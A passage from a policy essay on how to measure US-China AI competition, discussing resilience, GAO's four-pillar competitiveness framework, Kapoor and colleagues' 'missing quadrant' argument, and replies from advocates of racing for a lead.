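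The last omission is resilience, or how well a society can withstand the misuse of AI. In the Faster, Please! interview, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, divides the competition with China into four parts: frontier models, use at home, sales abroad and resilience. He says resilience isn't zero-sum and that it is becoming "almost the whole ballgame" because frontier models are now so capable. He still wants American models to stay ahead, and he has just written a study of how the two countries compete to install compute around the world.

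For computer security, a reasonable indicator is how quickly organizations repair flaws that hackers are known to be exploiting. In its 2025 survey of data breaches, Verizon found that organizations had fully repaired only about 54% of such flaws in routers and other devices at the edge of their networks, and the median repair took 32 days. Slower repairs make an American lead less useful to defenders. The figures come from organizations that let someone scan their systems, so small hospitals and water utilities may well do worse. They also cover only hacking, and there is no comparable annual figure for how quickly a country could detect an engineered virus and produce a vaccine.

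### GAO's framework

Four senators, two from each party, asked GAO for a way to judge how the United States compares with other countries in AI. GAO published its answer in May 2026 after nearly two years of work. GAO calls a country competitive if it performs "as well as or better than" others toward a chosen outcome. Two countries can both meet that definition, though they couldn't both be dominant.

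GAO sorts what matters into four pillars:

- **Science and technology:** research, software, hardware, data and digital infrastructure.
- **Human capital:** the workforce, education and the movement of skilled people.
- **Governance:** laws, regulations and policies, and responsible practices such as protecting privacy.
- **Economy:** investment, financing and trade.

Data centers and notable models, the two things behind the proposed measures, both belong to the first pillar.

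An analyst using the framework starts with the outcome that policymakers want, such as high-wage jobs, better health or influence over global standards. The analyst then picks indicators, which GAO divides into drivers (conditions that help bring about the outcome) and signals (which show progress toward it). For example, spending on research is a driver of better models, and the number of businesses using AI is a signal of adoption. After collecting and comparing the data, the analyst proposes policies, mostly by looking for weak drivers that the government could strengthen.

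GAO works through an example in which policymakers want to help their companies export AI. Its analysts choose influence over global AI standards as the outcome and find in the literature that this influence depends on technical expertise, collaboration and market influence. They then rank countries using indicators of research and education, among others.

The ranking would change if the senators wanted a different outcome, such as AI improving Americans' health. The analysts might then look at electronic health records, which GAO lists as a possible indicator, along with training for nurses and the number of hospitals using AI. They might leave out data center capacity, since hospitals can rent compute. A country with modest data centers and excellent medical records could come first.

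This is why no one can use the framework to judge whether the United States is winning until someone decides what the country is trying to achieve. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, GAO didn't assess current American competitiveness, and one of the report's managers says the agency is working on a second phase. The first phase does at least prevent the common mistake of collecting whatever data are available and deciding afterward what they mean.

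The framework deals with harm less thoroughly. GAO tells analysts to consider undesired outcomes, such as rising energy demand, permanent job losses, and cyberattacks on AI systems. It notes that these can happen whether or not a country is competitive, as the two imaginary countries illustrate. But undesired outcomes aren't one of the four pillars, and GAO asks analysts to include remedies only "where appropriate." An analyst could follow all four steps and still rank the second country first. GAO's lists of possible indicators are also very long, with entries as remote from AI as fixed telephone lines, so an analyst who wanted a particular result would have many indicators to choose from to support it.

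### An argument for reforming institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and argue that institutions will decide much of what AI does for people. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI is best understood as a technology like electricity or the internet. In November 2026, when the two and Bommasani announced a new research organization, they described AI as transformative and expected it to keep improving quickly. They still think that people and organizations will change more slowly than models, and so will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

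Kapoor and colleagues chart responses to AI on two axes, based on how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and a real benefit. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing model development. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing professions and rules against change. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people work in the "missing quadrant," which takes both seriously.

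Their main example is medicine. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a drug takes three years and testing it takes seven. A perfect model that found drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven. A reform that safely cut testing to four years would do the same with today's models, and both together would cut the total to four. Having a better model six months before China would bring the first drug forward by six months at most. A government that measured only its lead over China would not count the reform as progress.

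They also call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks and want it to become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so making American models behave well can't be the only protection. This part of the argument is hard to dispute after an open-weight Chinese model built working attacks on Firefox. Even a long lead over China doesn't take such a model away from people who have already downloaded it.

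The claim about pace is weaker. If AI automates AI research, capabilities could improve so fast that institutions have no time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues are testing this possibility. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had produced, and they see a growing difference between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This evidence is useful, but it covers particular agents, and new models arrive every few months, so they plan to repeat the test. If they turn out to be wrong about pace, the case for resilience gets stronger, because defenders would face more dangerous models sooner, but the case for patiently reforming drug trials or the courts gets weaker.

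### What advocates can reply

Supporters of the objective can answer that no single goal has to cover everything. People don't blame the Federal Reserve for failing to reduce crime, because other parts of government are responsible for that. This answers the complaint that a lead in AI doesn't measure trust or electricity bills, but it fails when officials use the goal to decide those other questions, as Trump did in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. If officials can override consumer protection for the sake of the race, they have to consider consumers' interests when deciding how to run it.

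A better reply treats the omitted matters as constraints. The government would try to increase its lead as much as it could within set limits. Suppose companies want to build 10 gigawatts, and 3 of those gigawatts would push household bills above the limit. The companies could build the other 7, or build all 10 and pay the extra cost themselves. Unlike in a composite index, extra gigawatts couldn't make up for bills above the limit, however large the Chinese program became.

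This reply holds in principle, but most of the limits don't exist yet. The September safety accord and the government's testing of new models before release are both voluntary. A limit also needs a number that people can trust. Electricity rates are a good candidate because regulators already set them. A cap on reported incidents would be a bad one because the easiest way to stay under it is to report less. Resilience doesn't work very well as a limit either, because a country wants as much of it as it can afford. It needs its own goal and an agency responsible for reaching it.

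The most serious reply is that if the United States fell behind, Americans might lose control over these matters altogether. That is true of some of them and not of others:

| Matter | What could change if China led | What Americans would still control |
|---|---|---|
| Model misbehavior | More Americans would use models from developers that publish few safety tests | Which models the government and critical industries may use |
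| Theft of models | American developers would have less worth stealing | Security at American companies |
| Jobs and incomes | American companies might earn less, leaving less to share | Taxes, wages and training |
| Electricity bills | Little | Who pays for new power lines |
| Public trust | People might trust foreign models less | Openness about accidents, and a say over local projects |
| Civil liberties | China could have more influence over what models say | What American police and agencies may do |
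| Concentration of power | Chinese companies might hold more of it | Competition law |
| Government competence | Little | Hiring and budgets |
| Resilience | Chinese hackers might find flaws first | How quickly Americans repair them |

The reply is strongest for resilience and for the behavior of the models Americans use, where being behind would make protection harder. But even there, American law can apply to a Chinese model, as it does to the one Airbnb runs on American servers. The reply fails for electricity bills and government competence, because Congress, the states and city councils make the decisions that affect them, whichever country has the best model.

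Advocates also have their own reason to care about the omissions. Three-quarters of Americans oppose local data centers, which threatens any target set in gigawatts, and public distrust could slow adoption. But someone who values consent only because it speeds up construction would not object to the second country, as long as it could keep building.
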